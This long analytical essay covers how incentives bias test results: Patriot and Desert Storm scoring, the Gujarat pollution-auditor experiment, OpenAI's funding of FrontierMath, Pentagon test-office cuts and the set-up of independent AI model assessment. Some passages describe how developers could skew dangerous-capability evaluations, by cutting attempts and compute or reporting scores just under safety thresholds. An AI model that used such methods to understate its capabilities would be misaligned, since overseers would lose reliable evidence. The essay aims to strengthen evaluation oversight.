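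Such a register would need to include only the tests whose results a developer intends to publish or to use in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Developers run thousands of small tests while they build a model, and nobody would read the entries if all of them were registered.

The main weakness of registration is that a developer can run a test privately in an afternoon, see a good score, and only then register the test. A medical researcher can't easily do this with a trial that takes five years and thousands of patients. One remedy is for an outside body to keep the questions secret and run the test on its own computers, so it has a log of every attempt. Another is to write new questions after the developer has registered the model. Where neither is possible, an auditor can compare the register with the developer's computing records, which should contain any large runs missing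 from the register.

Some plans are too sensitive to publish, such as those describing how to attack a computer network. The developer can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a single word. An auditor who later sees the plan can recompute the code to check that the plan hasn't changed. The fingerprint does not show how many other plans the developer wrote, so the register must also number the entries and require an outcome for each.

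A developer may prefer a low score on tests for dangerous abilities, and the lowest of 27 equally noisy scores will be about 20 points too low. The register should therefore cover reassuring results as strictly as impressive ones, and an auditor who finds one reassuring result should ask how many other tests the developer ran.

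## Who runs the test and who pays for it

Most of the people who published inflated figures about these weapons and AI models believed in the systems and stood to gain if they worked. Belief and self-interest can raise a success rate without any dishonesty, and few of these people seem to have lied.

Incentives can affect the choice of test. The Army's testers had sensible reasons for aiming away from the Bradley's ammunition, but a tester whose job depended on finding the vehicle's weaknesses would not have chosen those ten shots. Incentives can also affect how people interpret doubtful results. Suppose 100 trials produce 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 doubtful cases. A tester who hopes the system works might count 20 of the doubtful cases as successes and report a 60 per cent success rate, while one who hopes it fails might count ten and report 50 per cent. Neither could prove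 the other wrong, because the disputed cases could reasonably be counted either way.

People also check bad news more carefully than good news. Suppose a system succeeds in exactly half of 100 trials, and the scorer mistakenly records five successes as failures and five failures as successes. The recorded rate is still 50 per cent. The developer's engineers, surprised by the failures, recheck every recorded failure and correct the five mistakes. Nobody rechecks the recorded successes, so the rate rises to 55 per cent, even though every correction was right.

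The Army's scoring of the Patriot shows a similar pattern. Hildreth found many gaps and contradictions in the data, which the Army had tended to resolve in favour of whichever source suggested a kill. Some congressional staff thought the Army's only method was to make the best case it could. But the Army scored one engagement as a failure even though its own rules would apparently have allowed it to claim a success.

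### The manufacturers' statements about Desert Storm

After the Gulf War, GAO compared what seven manufacturers had said in advertisements, brochures and company reports with the evidence from combat. Several had claimed that their products worked in any weather:

| Product and maker | Maker's statement | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter, General Dynamics | "No matter what the weather, day or night" | Clouds, haze, humidity, smoke and dust hampered its guided weapons and sometimes made them unusable |
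| A-6E bomber, Grumman | Destroyed targets "in any weather, day or night" | The same conditions limited its infrared sensor and its laser |
| Tomahawk missile, McDonnell Douglas | Can be launched "in any weather" | Weather was less of a problem at launch than near the target, where the missile used an optical system |

All three statements have some basis. In bad weather, the F-16 and the A-6E could still drop unguided bombs by radar, though less accurately, and the statement about the Tomahawk may be literally true. But a reader who had just watched guided bombs hit their targets on television would probably have assumed that "any weather" applied to guided bombs too.

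Lockheed used a misleading comparison. It wrote that F-117s made up less than 2.5 per cent of the coalition's tactical aircraft but attacked 31 per cent of the first day's targets, which suggests that each did the work of 12 ordinary aircraft. But the 2.5 per cent is a share of all the aircraft deployed, including those that could not drop bombs. GAO calculated that F-117s were 32 per cent of the American aircraft able to deliver laser-guided bombs with warheads for hardened targets, and that planners had assigned them 35 per cent of the first day's strategic targets. GAO's comparison may be too narrow, since other aircraft could have attacked some of those targets with ordinary bombs, but it is much fairer than Lockheed's.

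Some manufacturers told GAO that they had little information about how their products had performed and had even relied on hearsay. They had no good data and no commercial reason to wait for any, so they were not necessarily hiding bad results.

GAO found that the Pentagon's statements about the same weapons were roughly as inaccurate as the manufacturers'. Lockheed described the F-117 as the only aircraft to attack downtown Baghdad, and two Air Force generals told Congress the same thing. But F-16s had attacked the headquarters of the Iraqi air force and of the ruling Baath Party in the city on the third day of the war. Although the Pentagon was the customer, it had already committed itself to these weapons and was asking Congress for money to buy more.

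GAO picked out the statements it wanted to examine, so its table does not show how often manufacturers exaggerate.

### The Patriot and the missile defence budget

Officials used the Patriot to argue for spending money before anyone had worked out how well it performed. Readers can follow this almost day by day in the official statements collected in Hildreth's report to Congress.

On 4 February 1991, during the war, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said while presenting his budget that he could think of no better argument for missile defence than the nightly Scud attacks. On 21 February he told a Senate committee that the Patriot had demonstrated the "technical efficacy" of missile defences, and used this to argue for a planned system against limited missile attacks from any source. President Bush told workers at Raytheon's factory that month that the Patriot was "proof positive that missile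 defense works". In April the director of the Strategic Defense Initiative told Congress that he could hardly imagine a better validation of the president's plans. Hildreth concluded that the Patriot's reputation helped justify requests for improvements to the Patriot, more money for the Initiative and a limited defence of the United States.

Cheney's arguments depend on the Patriot's success, except for the first, since the Scuds were a threat whether or not anything could stop them. Yet the Army's first classified analysis did not reach him until a few months after the war, and the Army later lowered its figures twice. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been weak evidence that a similar defence could protect the United States, because that defence would have to stop much faster missiles.

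Some officers were more careful. Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly told reporters in January that it was very hard to establish what had happened within a few hours of an attack, and that in some cases nobody would ever know for certain. But by 1992, an Army analyst who scored the Patriot at 20 per cent would have contradicted the president and the defence secretary, and weakened the argument for a large budget request. Analysts therefore had a reason to read doubtful cases generously, even without being ordered to.

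### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Stories like these cannot show how much incentives matter, because nobody knows what the same people would have reported under different incentives. Economists tested this directly in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with the private auditors who measure pollution from factories (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

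Since 1996, Gujarat had required the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and sample its waste water and air emissions. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

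The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 under the old system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
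- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. This allowed a comparison of reported and actual pollution in both groups:

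| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in audits over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particle limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent of them above it. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

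Part of the gap under the old system may have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, while the engineers arrived unannounced. But advance notice cannot easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why auditors charged less than their work cost. It also cannot explain the improvement, since auditors announced their visits under both systems.

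Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new one. So the result came from changing the terms of the audits, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator seldom closed a plant that was slightly over the limit but often took severe action against one at ten times the limit, so accurate reports exposed the worst polluters to the greatest risk of punishment.

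The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, but an average that depends so much on a few plants could easily differ in another sample. They tentatively estimated the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300.

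### Why no single feature can take the credit

The 233 plants received the new system as a package, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not which parts were necessary. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, might get none of the benefit.

The four features probably depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody rechecks their readings, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If engineers recheck the readings but the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the samples. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to separate the effects.

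The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system, so there is some evidence about its separate effect. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and at around the same time auditors received new plants and learned how the researchers scored their accuracy. The bonus probably helped, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

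Many of the Gujarat auditors fabricated readings, which is worse than interpreting doubtful cases generously, so the experiment does not prove that the same reforms would correct unintentional bias. Duflo and colleagues cite studies suggesting that accountants closely involved with a client cannot stay impartial, even if they want to. If so, random assignment might help even honest auditors, but a penalty for lying would not.

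The results also may not carry over directly to AI. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney again, but teams testing an AI model may disagree about what to measure. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI's 25 per cent score for o3 on FrontierMath in December 2024 led to a second dispute, about who had paid for the test. Epoch AI had announced the benchmark that November without naming a sponsor. It first thanked OpenAI in a revised version of its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3. In January 2025 an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI had told them to keep the problems off email to prevent leaks,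 so many had assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. For those, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement had not stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

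Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had trained o3 on the problems but had received no answer by publication.

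A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the FrontierMath problems and solutions before it announced its score. If OpenAI tested many experimental models on those problems and kept the ones that did best, its final model would suit the test unusually well, for the same reason that the best of 27 versions gets too high a score. Other companies could not do this.

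The 50 problems with secret solutions provide only a weak check. If a model scores about 25 per cent, the margin of error is 12 points for its score on those 50 problems and about 13 points for the difference between that score and its score on the other 250. The check could easily have missed an increase from 17 to 25 per cent caused by access to the solutions.

Nothing in the dispute showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch AI later tested the released o3 and published a score of about 10 per cent, so OpenAI's money did not stop it from reporting an unwelcome result. The right to publish was probably the most valuable term in the contract. The secrecy did more obvious harm, because it hid a fact that readers needed to judge the December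 score and that the mathematicians might have wanted to know before agreeing to help. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An outside evaluator may depend on an AI developer for access to a model before release, or to a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to avoid offending the developer. It may describe a failure in milder words, or spend an extra week looking for a fault in its own set-up before reporting the failure.

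Payment creates a similar problem, especially if the evaluator hopes for repeat business. Credit rating agencies face it when the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

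Letting a developer decide which evaluators may publish can distort the published results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer hires five firms to measure the same ability and lets only the firm with the highest score publish. Luck will tend to make that score too high, as it does when a developer reports the best score from several versions of a model. The firm that publishes may not know that the other four exist.

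Evaluators that depend on a developer can still be useful. A test done with the developer's cooperation may reveal more than one done without it, because the evaluator can switch off safeguards and inspect the model's reasoning. It is easier to protect the evaluator's right to publish, including the right to list which requests the developer refused, than to remove the dependence.

### When a developer wants a low score

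A weapons maker almost always wants a high score, and a polluting plant wants a low reading. An AI developer wants high scores when it is selling a model, but a high score on a test of breaking into computer networks may oblige it to delay the release or pay for stronger protections. The same team can therefore make opposite choices on the two tests, all of them defensible:

| Choice | When a high score helps | When a low score helps |
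|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Best of ten | One |
| Computing budget | Large | Small |
| Partly completed task | Success | Failure |
| Surprisingly low score | Look for a fault in the set-up | Accept it |

An auditor can look for this pattern by comparing how many hours and how much computing the developer spent on each kind of test.

If a safety rule applies only above a certain score, some developers will probably report scores just below it, as the Gujarat auditors did with the pollution limit. Another check is to look for a cluster of such scores. Only a few leading models come out each year, so a cluster could easily be chance, but it would be a good reason to repeat those tests first.

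Developers do not always follow their incentives, which can also be hard to identify. OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra when it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability, although a reassuring result would have been cheaper. But warning that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises its power, and a developer may fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation if it understates a risk. So it is safer to ask what decision depends on a particular score than to assume that developers always exaggerate or always understate what their models can do.

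### The interests of auditors and critics

People who challenge a claim can also gain from the result. A congressional auditor is more likely to get into the newspapers by finding an inflated figure than by confirming the official one. Opponents of missile defence had as much reason to want the Patriot to fail as its supporters had to want it to succeed. Nira Schwartz stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered from TRW. Organisations that warn about dangerous AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming test, and writers who doubt AI progress attract readers when a model fails. Benchmark creators benefit when the best models do badly on their tests, because there is little demand for another test that every model passes.

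Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", according to Fortune. He had a point about the presentation, because OpenAI later released a different model to the public and few people had known who paid for the test. But his verdict was predictable from such a critic, and it was not evidence that OpenAI had cheated.

A stake in the result is a reason to check someone's work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. Two of the three people who constructed a case in which the Patriot video method fails worked for Raytheon, but their example appears sound. The people who recheck audits also need to be checked. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who rechecked Gujarat's auditors might have begun to collude with them if the arrangement had lasted longer.

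### Questions to ask about an assessor

- Who chose the assessor, and can the developer replace it after a bad result? Gujarat's plants could shop around for a lenient auditor.
- Who pays, and did they fix the fee before the test? A fee too low to cover the work is also a warning sign, because the assessor may not have done it.
- How much of the assessor's income or access depends on this developer? Losing one client in fifty is much easier to risk than losing the only one.
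- Who chose the tasks, the version of the model and the computing budget? An independent grader cannot correct for a test that the developer designed to be easy.
- Who has seen the questions and answers, and since when? A promise not to train on them leaves open whether the developer used them to choose between models.
- Can the assessor publish without permission? This should cover the name of the sponsor and any test the developer refused, as well as the score.
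- Does somebody else recheck a random sample of the results? The sample should include successes and failures, whichever of them the developer would prefer.
- What would the assessor gain from the opposite result? If a critic's funding depends on finding danger, or a government institute's on finding something to report, their doubtful cases deserve the same second look as the developer's.

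## Keeping a weapons test office independent

Two U.S. government offices check the Pentagon's claims about its weapons. The Pentagon test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is part of the Defense Department and starts work before a weapon goes into full production. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and usually starts later, when a committee asks for an audit.

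| | Pentagon test office | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Usually starts | Before the operational test, by approving the plan | When Congress asks, often after the weapon is in use |
| Evidence | Any Pentagon record it needs, and its own observers at tests | Existing records and interviews |
| Can hold up | The test, and full production until its report arrives | Nothing |
| Who can cut its staff | The Secretary of Defense | Congress |

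The test office has more power over weapons, but its independence is easier to take away. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by more than half.

### The 1983 law

Congress created the office in 1983. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, cites the M16 rifle as an example of what had gone wrong before then, since troops received it without adequate testing and it failed in combat. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the current law and lists its amendments.

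The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President can dismiss the director, but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The law originally required the director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress removed that requirement in 1993, so the law no longer protects the director's place in the hierarchy. A year later, Congress gave the director the right to take any view about testing to the Secretary without another official's approval.

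The director may see any Pentagon record the work requires and may send observers to any operational test and to the preparations for it. The same rights apply to tests by the Missile Defense Agency.

The director's power to delay a programme comes from another part of the law, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. A major programme cannot begin operational tests until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. It cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batch of a new weapon, until the tests are over and the director has reported on them. In the report, the director must state whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or programme documents does not count as an operational test.

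Congress receives the same text of the director's report as the Secretary, who may attach comments but cannot soften it. However, the law requires only a report, not a favourable one, so a Secretary could approve full production after reading that a weapon does not work. Caspar Weinberger, for example, could have rejected the office's finding on the Sergeant York and kept the gun. The Pentagon may also put a weapon into use before the report is ready, in which case the director must deliver the report as soon as practicable.

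This limit is defensible because a Secretary may reasonably prefer a flawed weapon to none during a war. But it makes the office's influence depend on whether Congress and the public can read its findings.

The law also limits the role of contractors in testing. The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A company that helped develop a weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. Funding is the weak point, because the money for the tests comes out of the weapon's own budget. A programme manager can't just underfund a test, since the director approves the funding, but every extra trial uses money that the manager would rather spend on something else.

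### The late audit of Desert Storm

The Gulf War ended in February 1991, and the Pentagon relied on its lessons in 1993 when it reviewed what forces it would need. The planners had access to the official hit rates for the F-117 and the Tomahawk, but GAO had not yet published its corrections. It published a summary in July 1996 and most of the classified detail in June 1997. Nobody can say whether better figures would have changed the review.

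GAO's conclusions were public for eleven months while most of the evidence behind them was still secret. When Air & Space Forces Magazine attacked the summary in 1996, its readers had little chance of checking either side's account against the data. Some of the secrecy made sense, since an enemy would like to know how often a missile misses and what weather blocks a laser, but Congress needed the same facts to decide which weapons to buy.

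GAO is still often late. Its audit of the Pentagon's test policies, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), took from August 2023 to December 2025. In November 2025, several months after GAO sent the Pentagon a draft, Hegseth ordered a new system for buying weapons, with less oversight of tests. GAO published the audit without assessing the change.

### Whether testing causes delay

The armed services have long resented the test office for delaying weapons and making them more expensive. Hegseth made a broader version of this argument in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In other words, he would accept more bad purchases if troops got good weapons sooner.

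Weapons testers have a reason to ask for more tests than are worthwhile. Many people will blame them if a weapon they approved fails in combat, but hardly anyone blames them when soldiers have to fight with an old weapon for two years while waiting for a better one.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on what it is likely to find. Suppose an extra trial costs $50 million, including the cost of the delay, and might reveal a fault that would cost $2 billion to fix after full production. If the chance of finding such a fault is 10 per cent, the trial saves $200 million on average, four times its cost. If the chance is 1 per cent, it saves only $20 million on average, and the critics are right that it isn't worth running.

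GAO looked into the complaint in 2015 and found serious disputes over testing in only a small share of the programmes the office oversaw. Most of the disputes it studied closely had a limited effect on cost and schedule.

In its 2025 audit, GAO blamed delays mostly on causes other than testing. Major programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 in 2019. Many begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in tests, and the schedule slips when the tests reveal faults. Those faults were already there, and troops would otherwise have discovered them, though a manager may see the delay as caused by testing.

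Testers do cause some delays. Officials at the Air Force's test centre told GAO that they had not usually shared their findings with a programme until the final report was signed. Engineers could have been fixing the faults in the meantime.

### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth ordered the reorganisation in a memorandum dated 27 May 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon’s weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*, he cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He estimated that the change would save $300 million a year. He ended all contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. He put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge.

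The percentage cut depends on which starting staff count is used. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the staff would fall from 94 (82 civilians and 12 military members) to 46. GAO later counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

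| What one counts | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Civilian staff | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Filled civilian posts, by GAO's count | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Authorised civilian posts, by GAO's count | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| The same, after a partial recovery | 126 | 45 | 64% |

None of these sources explains why one count of the civilians is 82 and the other 106.

The list of programmes under the office's oversight also shrank. On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the list had 251 programmes. Two days later the office posted a new list, dated 31 July, without 94 of them, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Follow Up Letter to the Department of Defense on Weapons Testing* (2025). The letter's own questions refer to 99 removed programmes, which is also POGO's figure. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) has the list falling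 from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, perhaps because GAO included classified programmes that the public list leaves out. All three counts amount to a cut of between 35 and 39 per cent. (Breaking Defense took 173 as the number before the removals, which would leave only about 83.)

Some of the removed programmes had finished their tests, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office decided that the rest no longer needed oversight, but outsiders can't tell how often it would have decided the same with a full staff. The removed programmes included the Army's planned replacement for many of its Black Hawk helicopters, one of its highest priorities.

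The promised saving is small compared with the sums at stake. Cancelling the Sergeant York alone saved the Pentagon about $2.2 billion in planned spending, more than seven times Hegseth's annual saving, even without adjusting for inflation. But this comparison somewhat overstates the office's value, because a smaller staff might also have caught such an obvious failure.

### The Golden Dome suspicion

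Golden Dome is President Donald Trump's plan to defend the United States against missiles with interceptors on the ground and in space. The Pentagon put its cost at $175 billion over three years. The law requires the test office to oversee any programme that will cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy, so Golden Dome was an obvious candidate for oversight.

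At the end of April 2025, the office told other Pentagon officials that it had put Golden Dome on its list of programs for test oversight. Bertrand reports in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked the office for a meeting a few days later. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a part in the project. Hegseth's cuts to the office followed within about a month.

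Several anonymous sources told reporters that the listing was the final provocation after years of friction between the office and the armed services. Military Times quotes one as saying the office had heard that Golden Dome "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". Officials had also worried that the office would delay the project and raise its cost.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Bertrand that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and would remove duplicated work. In June a senator asked Hegseth whether the two were connected. He replied that the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome" and mentioned years of delay, according to Global Defence Technology's *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*. Hegseth's answer is weaker than Parnell's because Golden Dome could still have been one concern among several.

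The timing fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it. The sources are anonymous, and at least one apparently worked for the office. The Pentagon was also planning to shrink its whole workforce by 5 to 8 per cent, though this hardly explains a cut of half or more. The Pentagon could have answered the critics by publishing the internal review. It has acknowledged that DOGE took part in that review, but as of May 2026 it had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). GAO examined the effects of the reorganisation but not the motive for it.

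The cuts may make the office more cautious even if the Pentagon's account is accurate. Future directors who consider listing a president's favourite project will know that the office was cut after the last director did so.

### What GAO found a year later

In June 2026 GAO reported that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes and reduced its capacity to oversee tests. The office had gained a technical director and a new area for space and strategic warfare, and it had won back some posts. The recovery was uneven:

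| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first column adds up to only 89 of the 126 posts, perhaps because it leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. Cyber testing has recovered nearly all its posts, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former number. This shift may be a sensible response to new threats, but the Army still buys vehicles and guns.

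The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, such as electronic warfare, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the data. The office had also lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's when they argued with the services.

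The staffing figures support the remaining staff's claim that they are overworked, though people who have lost colleagues could be expected to say so. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post in 2024 and early 2025, and nearly four after both its list of programmes and its staff had shrunk. This is a rough measure, since not every post belongs to an action officer.

GAO reported an increased risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any case of this. Such cases would be hard to find because a smaller office will document fewer faults even if the weapons have not improved. Less careful searching had raised the Patriot's score in the same way.

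The office's formal mandate does not cover the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for new weapons. In 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it had only 15 of about 110 on its oversight list. Action officers feared that the services could choose this route to avoid the tests required by law, but did not tell GAO that any service had done so. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should add these programmes to the office's mandate.

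Congress had already responded in part with a December 2025 act that required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and to fund help from outside research centres. But the act also gave the director a new duty to keep operational testing in line with the objectives of the Pentagon's system for buying weapons. If the main objective is speed, a Secretary could use that duty to argue against a slow test. In January 2026 Congress also praised the office in a statement attached to a spending bill, although Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026) notes that the statement was not legally binding. Congress asked for a report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May.

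### The missing reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

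The official's argument is a weak reason for hiding old reports. Foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy them, and on 17 August the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the address. POGO has since posted links to copies. The argument does have some merit, because each report is unclassified but a machine that processes all of them may detect a pattern that no single report reveals. It applies better to future reports, where the Pentagon might have to choose between keeping information from an enemy and giving it to the voters who elect Congress.

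The law already seems to require a public report. The director must give Congress a version of the annual report that is unclassified and free of controls on who may see it. POGO points to a second statute, which requires the Pentagon to publish the reports it must send to Congress, and thinks removing the reports broke both laws. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August to restore them.

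In July the House voted 216 to 212 to pass a 2027 defence bill that includes a section on the office's deputy directors. The Senate had not passed its own version by mid-September, and POGO expected the two chambers to negotiate a final text.

### Bringing testers in early

In a December 2025 audit, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers while a programme is still writing its acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the weapon. GAO reviewed documents from eight programmes, and officials from nearly half of them said they had not asked testers for advice at that stage. Navy testers said managers have little incentive to involve them early, because many prefer to put off testing while they work on other problems.

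Early advice from testers can produce better evidence. Air Force testers told GAO that they depend on acquisition officials to secure a weapon's data and computer models in the contract, and that negotiating for these afterwards had sometimes taken an extra year. A tester advising the Patriot's designers in the 1980s might have insisted on a built-in data recorder, which would have settled much of the later argument. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

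Testers who help shape a weapon may find it harder to fail it. The risk is small if they advise only on how to measure performance, for example by asking for a recorder or a clear success criterion, but much larger if they advise on the design, because a bad result would then reflect on their own judgement. Current law makes a similar distinction for the director, who may advise on the developer's tests but may not be responsible for them. Most of GAO's recommendations carry little of this risk because they concern access to data and the planning of tests.

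Two of the methods GAO favours need more care. In integrated testing, the developer's testers and the operational testers share their data. This can shorten the final operational test, but the data may come from trials whose conditions the developer chose. The second method uses a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a particular weapon that testers can run through thousands of simulated conditions. The manufacturer usually builds it, so a tester who relies on it also relies on the manufacturer's assumptions. The law rules out an assessment based "exclusively" on simulation, but a test with three real shots and 10,000 simulated ones might satisfy it.

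The office could get most of the benefit by separating advice from evaluation. One group would advise the programme from the start, and its advice would be recorded. A second group, with no part in that advice, would choose some of the final trials, keep them secret from the manufacturer and write the report. This would require more staff, but in January 2026 the office had five civilian posts for all of the country's land weapons.

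## Setting up independent assessment of AI

The government bodies that test AI models in Britain and the United States lack the Pentagon test office's legal power to see records and delay production. Like private assessors, they depend on an agreement with the developer, and its terms largely determine what an assessor can find and who learns of it.

### Who orders the assessment

Independent assessments of AI models usually involve the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

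A developer that commissions an assessment can give the assessor access to unreleased models and internal records, but it can also choose not to commission one. An assessor acting on its own initiative needs nobody's permission, but it generally sees only what an ordinary user sees. A customer can insist that a model be tested on the customer's own tasks and under its own conditions, though few customers are important enough to get access before release.

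A legal requirement also covers developers that would rather not take part. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge is quicker to obtain than a law but easier to abandon. If only the careful companies keep it, they bear a cost that careless companies avoid.

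### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A developer that picks its own assessor can start quickly and choose someone who knows the field. It can also choose someone lenient, as polluting plants in Gujarat could when they picked their own auditors.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, when announcing the arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. One audit fee hardly matters to a firm as large as Accenture, but a consulting firm may hope to sell the same client other services.

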